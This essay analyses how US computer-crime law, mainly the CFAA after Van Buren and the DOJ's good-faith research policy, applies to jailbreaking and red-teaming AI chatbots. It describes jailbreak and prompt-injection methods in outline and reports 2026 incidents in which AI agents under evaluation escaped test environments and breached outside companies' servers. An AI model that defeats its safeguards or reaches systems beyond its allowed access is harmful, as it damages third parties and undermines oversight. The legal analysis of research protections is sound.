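# US protections for good-faith security research as a precedent for AI red-teaming

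## What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main US anti-hacking law. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to protect a narrow group of computers, mostly ones that held national-security or financial data or belonged to the government. In 1996 it extended the law to what is now effectively any computer connected to the internet. Federal prosecutors enforce the CFAA, and private companies sue under it. Security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's systems so that someone can fix them, have long feared the law because their methods can resemble a malicious hacker's. People who test AI systems now have the same worry.

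A researcher might pay for an account with a commercial chatbot and write prompts to get an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. An input that succeeds is a jailbreak. Jailbreaking is one technique of AI red-teaming, which means testing an AI system for flaws by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. Some legal writers also call jailbreaks "prompt injection", a term for text crafted to make a model follow instructions that its operator did not intend, such as a command hidden in a web page that the model reads. In this example, the provider's terms of service, the contract that the researcher accepted when signing up, forbid getting around the safeguards.

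A researcher who tests a provider's AI system may fear prosecution, a civil suit or a closed account. Only the government can prosecute, and a conviction brings a criminal record and possibly prison. The provider can sue for money or for an order to stop, under the CFAA or for breach of contract. It can also close the account without going to court. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, observe that companies often decide against suing researchers because suits cost money and look bad, though now and then a company sues to deter others, even when it expects to lose. On the criminal side, a 2022 Justice Department policy advises federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Closing an account is by far the cheapest of these steps, and no prosecution policy or court ruling on hacking prevents it.

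Liability under the CFAA also depends heavily on where the model runs. A researcher who tests a hosted model is using the provider's computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can download them and run the model locally. Park and Albert explain that research involving only one's own devices generally does not violate the CFAA, because there is no unauthorized access. The license for the weights may still forbid the test, and violating it may be a breach of contract, but that is not a crime.

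### Elements and penalties

The CFAA contains several offenses, some aimed at malware, fraud or the sale of passwords. The broadest, and the one that worries researchers most, is § 1030(a)(2), which makes it a crime to get information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has, which the statute calls exceeding authorized access.

Under the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a case about an AI shopping assistant, a company that sues under this provision must prove that the defendant (1) intentionally accessed a computer (2) without authorization or in excess of it, and (3) thereby obtained information (4) from a "protected" computer, and that (5) the violation caused one or more people a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. For a hosted chatbot, "authorization" and "loss" are harder to interpret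 than "protected", which covers servers on the internet, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), a dispute over the copying of web pages.

Under the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, the basic offense is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain, or to further another crime or tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. It rises to ten years for someone with an earlier conviction under the same law. Most civil suits require $5,000 of loss, which is separate from the information's value, but a prosecutor can bring the basic charge without showing any loss.

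Courts interpret the CFAA's terms the same way in civil and criminal cases. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, regards the CFAA as primarily a criminal statute. It therefore applies the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favor, even when one company is suing another. If a company persuades a court to read "without authorization" broadly in a commercial dispute, that reading also broadens the federal crime, so researchers have reason to follow business lawsuits unrelated to research.

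Most states also have their own computer-crime laws, as Park and Albert point out. California's, Penal Code § 502, punishes anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system. Like the CFAA, it allows private suits.

### Van Buren v. United States

Until 2021, federal courts disagreed about what makes access unauthorized. Breaking a confidentiality agreement could be enough in the First Circuit, and breaking an employer's rules on database use could be enough in the Eleventh. The Ninth Circuit had rejected both ideas because it feared turning a hacking law into a "sweeping Internet-policing mandate". Ronald Mann noted in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that the Supreme Court had not taken a serious look at the statute before *Van Buren*.

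Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia with a valid login to a law-enforcement database. He ran a license-plate search in exchange for about $5,000 (IPWatchdog, 2021) from a man who wanted to know whether a certain woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren's superiors had told him to use the database only for work. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding authorized access, a jury convicted him, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction.

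Much of the argument in the Supreme Court concerned the word "so" in the CFAA's definition of exceeding authorized access, which is using one's access to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to refer to the circumstances, and argued that Van Buren was not entitled to get the record in that way, for that purpose. His lawyers took it to refer to the means that the definition had just mentioned, a computer that the person has permission to use. On their reading, the only issue was whether he could get the record with his login, and he could. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* explains that the majority adopted his lawyers' reading and asked whether the information came through access that the user already had.

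Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for a six-to-three majority that a person exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with permission and then taking information from files, folders, databases or other areas that are off-limits to him. A person does not exceed authorized access by looking at information already open to him for a bad reason.

Barrett drew support from how the statute's two phrases fit together. "Without authorization" covers outside hackers, who have no permission to enter the computer, while "exceeds authorized access" covers inside hackers, who have permission to enter one part but go on into another that is closed to them. Barrett wrote that liability under both depends on a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" into whether a person can enter the system or a given area within it, whatever their purpose. The government's reading would have treated the phrases inconsistently,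 making one about entry and the other about motives.

Congress had also removed a reference to the user's purpose from an earlier version of the statute, which weighed against the government's reading. That reading would have criminalized "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", a phrase quoted in the Federalist Society's summary. Employers often restrict office computers to business use, and under the government's reading an employee who sent a private email or read the news on one would have committed a federal crime.

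Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. Thomas argued that the statute's text, its history and ordinary principles of property law all favored the government. He reasoned that permission to use another person's property usually comes with limits, so a valet may take a car to park it but not for a joyride. This is a fair account of how people think about permission, and AI providers' terms likewise allow some uses of a model and forbid others. After *Van Buren*, a limit on purpose may still be enforceable as a contract or a workplace rule, but breaking it is not by itself an offense under the Act.

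The majority also looked at the part of the CFAA that allows civil suits. The U.S. Code defines "loss" as a victim's reasonable costs, including those of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring data, and revenue lost because service was interrupted. In Barrett's view, the definitions of "loss" and "damage" concern technological harms of the kind hackers cause, such as corrupted files, and fit poorly with the misuse of information that someone was allowed to see.

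Courts disagree about how strictly this limits a company that sues. In *hiQ* the Ninth Circuit took *Van Buren* to mean that civil plaintiffs must show technological harm. Some lower courts have also limited loss in this way. Park and Albert cite a 2024 ruling in a suit by X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had studied its platform. Other courts have counted the cost of investigating an intrusion as loss, and in the Amazon case the Ninth Circuit left the scope of the loss provision undecided. An ordinary chatbot jailbreak corrupts no files, so on the narrow view the provider may have no loss. On the broad view, having a few engineers spend a week tracing the prompts would easily cost more than $5,000.

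### What closes a gate

*Van Buren* makes liability depend on gates that limit access to a computer, but the Court did not define a gate. In footnote 8, Justice Barrett wrote that the Court "need not address" whether the inquiry depends only on technological (or "code-based") limits or also on "limits contained in contracts or policies".

In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Orin Kerr (2021), a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt the code-based approach, was puzzled that it refused to let a workplace policy decide the case and then left open whether policies count. One possible answer is that rules about purpose differ from rules about entry. "Use this database only for police work" limits purpose, and after *Van Buren* breaking such a rule does not by itself violate the Act. "Nobody outside the payroll office may open this folder", on a folder without a lock,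 limits entry, and the footnote leaves room for a court to hold that breaking this rule does violate the Act.

The next footnote suggests a code-based test by linking authorization to authentication, the check of a user's credentials that lets the user past a computer's access gate. Kerr favors authentication as the test, but he does not think technology alone can settle whether access is authorized. He argues that some obstacles website owners put up are real barriers while others are speed bumps, and that the line between them depends partly on shared ideas of what invades another person's private space. In his view, the Court identified the right question and left the lower courts to answer it.

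The best-known ruling since *Van Buren* concerns public web pages. HiQ Labs, a small analytics company, used automated programs to copy LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and sold employers predictions about which of their workers other firms might recruit. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter that invoked the CFAA and mentioned technical measures to block the copying. HiQ sued first and won an order that preserved its access to the profiles. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 it upheld the order again.

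The Ninth Circuit divided computers into three kinds: those open to the general public, those that require authorization the user has, and those that require authorization the user lacks. The gates are up for the second kind and down for the third, but a public web page has no gate. The judges reasoned that when the owner of such a page turns one visitor away, people would ordinarily call that a ban rather than a lack of authorization. So neither the letter nor the blocking measures made hiQ's copying a likely violation.

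The hiQ decision is limited. It came at the preliminary injunction stage, where hiQ needed only to raise serious questions, and the judges noted that website owners might still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or trespass. The CFAA can also apply where no password is required. Park and Albert describe courts finding CFAA liability over a shared online document that anyone with its random-looking address could open, and over a misconfigured server that accepted commands without requiring a login. They conclude that the CFAA is less likely to apply the easier a server is to find and enter without special tools or knowledge.

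The Ninth Circuit's leading case on systems with a login predates *Van Buren*. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. With its users' consent, it accessed their Facebook accounts and, in a promotional campaign, caused messages to be sent to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, then sued after Power got around the block and continued. According to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Vachani* (2016), a summary of the case under the name of Power's founder, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms of use "without more" cannot create liability under the CFAA, but that accessing a site after its owner has explicitly withdrawn permission can. Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough before the letter, but knew afterwards that it was not.

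Fortune (2016) reported that Kerr immediately criticized the Facebook ruling as too broad. The ruling does give site owners considerable power, since terms that could not make a visitor liable under a hacking law when posted on a web page may come close to doing so once a lawyer puts them in a letter. But the Ninth Circuit reaffirmed it in *hiQ*, explaining that the cases came out differently because Facebook's data was behind a password, so Facebook's letter revoked permission to access it.

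Some courts elsewhere have reasoned similarly since *Van Buren*. In 2022, a federal court in Utah accepted that contract terms combined with a cease-and-desist letter can indicate a lack of authorization. The same month, one in Virginia rejected a claim by a company that had done nothing to warn the defendant or keep it out. It is unclear whether blocking an internet address withdraws permission. Park and Albert advise researchers to talk to a lawyer if they are blocked, and to stop and talk to one if they receive a letter. The researcher with the paid chatbot account starts in a safer position because the login is valid and the provider has not withdrawn access. A letter from the provider revoking permission could change that, and a researcher who then came back through a friend's account would be in much the same position as Power Ventures.

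## Whether jailbreaking an AI model is unauthorized access

As of early August 2026, no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Scholars have debated the issue since before chatbots were popular. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked whether the law covers people who fool a machine-learning system without breaking into it. They imagined someone defacing a stop sign so that a driverless car reads it as a speed limit, a shoplifter whose makeup confuses face recognition, and an employee who queries a medical model until he can reconstruct the patient data behind it. They found plausible arguments on both sides. They warned that a court that treated defacing the stop sign as hacking would struggle to explain why wearing the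 makeup past an airport camera was not hacking too.

*United States v. Kane* concerned a gambler who found that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer, but would not apply the CFAA because Kane had not circumvented any security. Like Kane, a jailbreaker uses only the inputs the system offers. But the poker machine had no safeguard against Kane's sequence, whereas a chatbot's developer has tried to make it refuse certain requests.

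### The argument for liability

A prosecutor or plaintiff who claims that a jailbreak violates § 1030(a)(2) must prove that the safeguard is a gate, that the prompt gets the user past it, and that the user obtains information as a result. A company that sues must also prove loss.

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024), a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that a jailbreak meets the requirements for the crime of unauthorized access. He reads *Van Buren* as making authorization depend on whether code stops a user from reaching something. He reasons that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content, so a user who knowingly bypasses that code is like one who gets around a login screen. He also compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form to make the database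 reveal or change restricted records. Orin Kerr has called SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal", and Kilovaty would treat jailbreaks the same way.

He also argues that generated text counts as information obtained from a computer, whether the system stored it or composed it on the spot. On intent, he cites an experiment in which a chatbot refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving until researchers added to the request a string of letters and symbols that nobody would type by accident.

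Kilovaty is probably right that a jailbreak meets the information and intent requirements. Courts have read "obtains information" so broadly that looking at data is usually enough, and a jailbreak is deliberate. It is harder to establish that the access is unauthorized. Kilovaty concedes that Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a speed bump is difficult to apply here, since nobody knows how good a safeguard must be to count as a barrier. He suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorization that gives more weight to the user's state of mind and the danger of the output. This is a large concession, because the present statute does not make authorization depend on how dangerous the information is. Kilovaty's full law review article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), proposes ways to separate serious manipulation from trivial cases so that prosecutors would pursue only the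 harmful ones.

The comparison with SQL injection also has a weakness. A successful SQL injection can give the attacker records from a closed part of a website's database. A jailbreak prompt runs on the same model and servers as any other prompt, but produces text that the developer didn't want the model to write. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, consider it a stretch to call this hacking, and expect the CFAA to give AI companies little help in enforcing their terms. They also noted that no model developer had yet gone to court to enforce its terms, though some had suspended accounts.

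AI companies sometimes describe deceptive prompting as hacking. In 2024, OpenAI told a federal court in its defense against a copyright suit that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use.

### How the answer varies with the attack

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) analyzed eight attacks on a machine-learning system, assuming that the attacker was a legitimate user bound by terms of service. Evasion, which means altering a query to get a desired response, was the attack most like a jailbreak. They found that it did not violate the CFAA even on the broad reading that some courts then followed, because the user had only tricked the system into a wrong answer. They found that inferring private training data, or copying a model by querying it many times, could create liability on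 the broad reading but not on the narrow one. Only attacks on the surrounding software, such as tampering with a model while others download it, violated § 1030(a)(2) on both readings. They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would reject the broad reading in *Van Buren*.

Three of the four, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, then wrote about large language models and were less confident. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024) concludes that "a reasonable case can be made" for liability, even for good-faith testing. Their doubt comes from *Van Buren*, which made an account holder's liability depend on reaching other "areas" of a computer. The areas of an office network are easy to identify. In a typical chatbot, a prompt passes through a filter, joins a hidden set of instructions called the system prompt, and goes into the model, whose response passes through another filter.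 The Supreme Court gave no guidance on whether any of these components is a separate area.

Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for both answers to whether jailbreaking is unauthorized access. Some passages describe a person entering an area that is closed to him. On that reading, a jailbreaker enters no new area, much like a thief who stands outside a locked house and tricks someone inside into telling him a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining information located in off-limits areas, which could cover forbidden output even if the user never left the chat window. The first reading seems better, since the Court defined access as entering a system or part of it, and the rule of lenity also supports that reading. No court has yet decided which reading applies to a language model.

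Albert and colleagues also consider § 1030(a)(5), which deals with damage. Part (A) covers people who knowingly send a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorization. Parts (B) and (C) cover intentional unauthorized access that causes damage and, for (C), also loss. Albert and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker types into the system, from indirect ones, which the attacker hides in a web page or file for someone else's AI to read.

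| Attack | Obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2)(C) | Sending damaging code, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Access causing damage or loss, § 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, only retrieves information | Liable if the attacker has no permission to use the system; plausible but uncertain for an account holder | Unlikely, since disclosure alone is not damage | (B) unlikely; (C) possible if the attacker has no permission and the provider bears costs |
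| Indirect, only retrieves information | Less likely, since an unwitting third party does the accessing | Unlikely, since disclosure alone is not damage | Much less likely, for want of intentional access |
| Direct, harms or repurposes the system | Possible but uncertain, and only if the attacker obtains information | Likely if it disrupts service or has lasting effects on other users | Possible only if the attacker has no permission |
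| Indirect, harms or repurposes the system | Uncertain; depends on treating the third party as the attacker's instrument | Possible, but intent is hard to prove | Uncertain, for the same reason |

For a red-teamer with a valid account, the risk under part (A) depends on whom the test affects. Albert and colleagues cite *Pulte Homes*, in which the Sixth Circuit held that a union had caused damage by flooding a company with calls and emails, because this reduced the company's ability to use its own systems. A prompt that crashes a chatbot or corrupts its answers for other customers could also cause damage in this sense, but one that produces a single bad answer in the tester's own session does not.

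According to *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, a strict reading of *Van Buren* may let an indirect attack succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access. The attacker never enters the victim's system, and the victim is authorized to use it.

Albert and colleagues also raise a possible First Amendment defense, since most jailbreaks are ordinary English sentences. In *MBTA v. Anderson*, Boston's transit authority sued MIT students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free, arguing that the talk would transmit damaging information to a computer. The judge suggested at a hearing that the statute's wording had a more technical meaning than the authority claimed, but the case settled without an opinion. A court could still decide that a prompt works like computer code and so deserves less protection than speech.

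### Four cases

A researcher who uses her own account to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb probably does not violate the CFAA. She has a valid login, and the model composes the answer from what it learned in training, so her conduct looks more like misuse of permitted access than unauthorized entry. Her position would be weaker if the provider kept the material in a separate system and screened who could reach it, because that would look more like an access barrier. Refusals trained into a model don't fit that description well, since the same model produces both the refusals and the answers.

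If the provider sued anyway, it would have to prove at least $5,000 in loss. If its engineers spent 60 hours dealing with the jailbreak, at $100 an hour, the total would be $6,000, but a court that requires technological harm could disregard all of it. A court that doesn't require such harm would still have to decide which hours went into responding to the jailbreak. Suppose the engineers spent 15 hours tracing the prompts, which cost $1,500, and 45 hours building a better filter, which cost $4,500. The CFAA's definition of loss includes restoring a system to its earlier condition, but a better filter improves on that condition. If a judge excluded the filter for that reason, the provider's loss would be $1,500, which is below the minimum.

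There is some recent support for counting loss broadly. In Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, the district judge included the hours Amazon's employees spent developing tools to block Perplexity's software and detect it in future. The Ninth Circuit later vacated her order for a different reason. Proving loss doesn't help a provider, however, if the customer's access was authorized.

The researcher faces much more legal risk if her prompt makes the chatbot reveal another customer's conversation. The provider stores that conversation under someone else's login, so it resembles the off-limits files in *Van Buren*, and the comparison with SQL injection works well. If the model instead recites private text that it memorized in training, her liability depends again on whether the CFAA requires her to enter an off-limits area or only to obtain information from it. The CFAA punishes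 intentional access, so a leak that surprises her is a weak basis for a charge. Repeating the prompt to see how many customers' conversations it reveals is a much stronger basis.

A researcher who opens a new account after a ban takes a legal risk even if she never attempts another jailbreak. The Ninth Circuit's Facebook decision suggests that once the provider has personally told her to stay out, using its computers even to send a harmless prompt is access without authorization. Albert and colleagues add that good motives would not protect her, because courts consider whether she intended to gain access, not why. She would also come within parts (B) and (C) of § 1030(a)(5), which do not apply to people who have permission. An automated suspension that gives no reason is weaker evidence that the provider has permanently barred her. If anyone can use the chatbot without logging in, she could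 argue from *hiQ* that access requires no authorization.

A researcher who runs a published model on her own computer avoids most of the unauthorized-access problem. As Henderson and Lemley point out, the developer has already handed over the whole model, so she has nothing left to break into. They also doubt that developers can rely on the license, because copyright may not protect model weights.

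### Amazon v. Perplexity

Researchers increasingly use software to run their tests, so it matters who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent does the work. The Ninth Circuit addressed this question on August 4, 2026, in a dispute about online shopping.

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself to websites, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent. In March 2026 a district judge,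 who had indicated that the decision was close, ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the order because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The judges started from *Van Buren*'s definition of access. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity saw only what the browser had already displayed. The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

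Amazon relied on the earlier Facebook ruling against Power Ventures. The judges replied that the earlier court had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and had analyzed only whether Power had permission. They also invoked the rule of lenity. Amazon's theory would have required a new interpretation of a criminal statute, and could have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime for using the Assistant.

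The judges limited their decision, saying that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents and leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as tort. On different facts, a company might control its agent closely enough to be the one gaining access. In footnote 5, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling but noted that it did not overturn the Facebook decision, which some had hoped it would. On September 10, the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

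Under this analysis, a researcher who uses an automated tool to send ten thousand jailbreak prompts to a hosted model is the one accessing the provider's computers, and the company that made the tool probably is not. The decision therefore helps toolmakers more than the people who use their tools. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, commented on McCarthy's post to ask whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose those users to criminal liability on the facts before them, but they did not decide whether the users had authorization. Their caution about novel readings of the CFAA should still help a researcher whose provider argues that jailbreaking is unauthorized access.

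### When an agent enters a stranger's server

An evaluator with full permission to test a model may still end up with an agent inside someone else's computer. This happened to two leading developers in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and breached the live systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. The models were being tested for hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they took about 17,000 actions in under two days with no direct human instruction. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that during cybersecurity evaluations its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet.

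A developer can permit tests of its own model but not entry to another company's servers, so the access here is clearly unauthorized. Loss is also easier to show, because the CFAA was written to cover costs like investigating a real intrusion and repairing the systems. Intent is harder to show, because both § 1030(a)(2) and § 1030(a)(5)(B) require that a person intentionally access the computer. If the agent is a tool, as in the Amazon case, the evaluator arguably accessed the other company's server, but an evaluator who believed the test was isolated did not intend to.

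Cohen and colleagues see a way around this in § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could be reckless. It may well be, but the recklessness standard in this provision applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

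The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not quite cover an evaluator whose agent reaches an outside system by accident. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had unintended effects on a car. Morris and Porsche both sent out their software deliberately, whereas an evaluator who wrongly thinks that an agent has no internet connection has not chosen to reach an outside system. An evaluator who sees the agent enter such a system and lets it continue is much closer to Morris. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment and containment measures before they reduce a model's safeguards, because the record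 could help them rebut a charge of recklessness.

The political climate has become less forgiving. In June 2026, before the disclosures, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to illegally access or damage computers. By the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was legally unsettled (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Senators from both parties have also pushed for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Their proposals would cover the makers of these models and their users, who include outside evaluators.

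## What counts as good-faith security research, and which AI testing it leaves out

On May 19, 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice rewrote *9-48.000*, a section of the Justice Manual, its handbook for federal prosecutors. Under the revised section, prosecutors should decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to be. A researcher's motives therefore help determine whether prosecutors should charge her, though they do not determine whether her access is authorized under the CFAA.

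To meet the definition, a person must act in good faith and access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". They must do the work in "a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The findings must serve "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them. The definition does not require the owner's permission.

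The department took this definition from copyright law. Its charging policy cites the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021). In that document, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, made recommendations on exemptions from a ban on breaking digital locks, including one for security research. Because the policy cites the document by date and page, a later, broader definition in copyright law would not automatically broaden the policy.

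### How the charging policy works

A researcher with a valid chatbot account may never need the good-faith clause, because other parts of the policy already rule out most charges against her. Prosecutors may charge her with access "without authorization" only if nobody with the power to authorize her had done so under any circumstances. They may charge her with exceeding her authorization only if code or configuration, rather than a contract, divides the computer into areas such as files, folders, user accounts or databases. They must also show that she knowingly entered an area that was closed to her unconditionally. A refusal trained into a model does not look much like such a division.

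Prosecutors also may not bring such a case solely because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the general public, even one that requires paid registration. The press release that accompanied the policy, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, gives examples of conduct that is not enough for a charge, such as embellishing a dating profile or using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them. The policy also rejects the theory that users automatically lose their authorization when they break the terms. Breaking a rule against jailbreaking would not, on its own, support a federal charge.

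The good-faith clause matters where these limits do not apply. If a provider sends a clear cease-and-desist letter and the researcher receives and understands it, the department will treat her as unauthorized from then on. It may also charge a user who gets into someone else's account. The policy's restrictions on proving authorization do not cover § 1030(a)(5)(A), the offense of sending damaging code, so a tester whose prompts crash a chatbot for other customers would also depend on the good-faith clause.

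Even then, the policy is only guidance. Its last paragraph disclaims any right enforceable in court, so a defendant could not have a charge dismissed because the prosecutor ignored the policy. However, prosecutors must consult the department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If that section formally recommends against a case, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead, and they need the Deputy's approval if the charge is exceeding authorized access. These checks may protect a researcher about as well as the definition does, since they make it hard for one zealous prosecutor to act alone.

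The policy does not bind states or companies that sue. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* makes the point about civil suits and also questions how much the policy changed. The department's announcement supports that doubt, because in it Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime".

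A later administration could also withdraw the policy. The 2022 text replaced one from 2014 and took effect the day it came out, and a new version could take effect just as quickly. A researcher who had relied on the 2022 text would then have no enforceable right to its protection, even for tests she ran while it was in force.

In May 2026, the policy was still in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual, with the same definition and the 2022 date. President Trump's June 2026 executive order made AI-assisted hacking a priority, but prosecutors can follow it and still decline cases against good-faith researchers. However, under the policy, they are also supposed to consider whether deterrence matters more because the conduct belongs to "a new or expanding area of criminal activity", and AI-assisted hacking is plainly such an area.

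### Three projects under the definition

Suppose three researchers each keep testing a chatbot after its provider has revoked their access by letter. One tries to extract private data from the model, another measures racial bias in its answers, and the third tries to get it to explain how to make a weapon. If a prosecutor considered charging them, each would need to fit the definition of good-faith security research.

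The hardest part to satisfy is "security flaw or vulnerability", which the policy does not define. The best guide to its meaning is the department's stated goal in enforcing the CFAA, which is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information stored in computer systems. A model that reveals private records breaches their confidentiality, so the data researcher is looking for a security flaw in the ordinary sense. This is probably true whether the records come from another customer's conversation or from the training data.

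Bias testing is much harder to qualify as good-faith security research. A researcher might submit thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and find that the chatbot gives lower scores to those with names common among Black Americans. This is a serious fault, but nobody has broken in, no data has leaked and the service is running normally. The policy treats integrity as a property of stored information, and none has been altered, so biased scores would not count as a lack of integrity.

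Whether the weapons researcher is studying a security flaw depends on how she gets the answer. If she uses a jailbreak, she can say she is testing whether an attacker could defeat a safeguard, as other researchers do with spam filters. If she asks a plain question and the model answers, she has found that the developer failed to train the model to refuse, but she hasn't defeated a safeguard. The instructions she gets could be identical in both cases. A skeptical prosecutor might add that even the jailbreak exposes no confidential record and damages no system, and that the danger lies in what a reader does with the text. The jailbreak still seems closer to security research than the plain question does, because she found a way around a protection someone had built.

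The word "solely" could be a problem for projects with several aims. A team that tests a model for data leaks and racial bias in the same session is not accessing it solely to investigate a security flaw. The definition is looser about the results, which need only be used "primarily" for security or safety. A researcher could publish a paper that also advances her career, but she could not use a security test as cover for collecting material for something else. The policy's example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owner.

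The requirement to avoid harm concerns how the researcher designs the test. The data researcher has to be careful, because success means seeing real people's information. She could plant invented records in an account she controls and try to extract those. If she must use real data, she could stop once she has enough to prove the leak. The weapons researcher could cut off an answer as soon as the model starts to comply, keep the transcripts secure and tell the developer before publishing the prompt. She would find it hard to defend posting a working recipe on a public website. Her subject also counts against her, because the policy elsewhere lists national security and public safety among the concerns that can favor prosecution.

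The bias researcher easily meets this part of the definition because her job applicants are fictitious. Her work is the least dangerous of the three, but it has the weakest claim to protection.

The reference to "security or safety" in the last part of the definition does not bring her work within it. That part describes how a researcher uses the results, and she must still have been investigating a security flaw. It also mentions the safety of people who use the service, whereas a biased hiring tool mainly harms applicants, who may never have used the chatbot. The word "safety" does help the weapons researcher, whose results a developer can use to make its service safer.

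People who measure bias can often avoid the problem because they rarely need to get around a safeguard. Someone who asks ordinary questions from a valid account is using the system as its provider intended. Bias researchers need the clause mainly when a provider objects to their work and tells them to stop using the system.

### HackerOne's request to the Justice Department

HackerOne, a company that organizes testing of its clients' systems by outside hackers, asked the department to close this gap. In a letter dated April 16, 2024, *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, praised the 2022 policy but noted that it covered research done for security purposes. She wrote that AI had created a need to test for other faults too, including bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. This wider field is called AI trustworthiness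 research.

Cohen asked the department to make clear that it would not prosecute good-faith red-teaming that looks for harms unrelated to security. The protection would still not cover extortion or taking large volumes of data. She also wanted the government, companies and civil society to agree on how outside testers should behave and report their findings, and she asked for the legal frameworks for sharing cybersecurity information to cover findings about AI trustworthiness too. HackerOne sells testing services and would benefit from such a policy, but it reads the existing policy correctly. Two years later, the Justice Manual did not include the protection she had requested.

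### Section 1201 and the AI proposal

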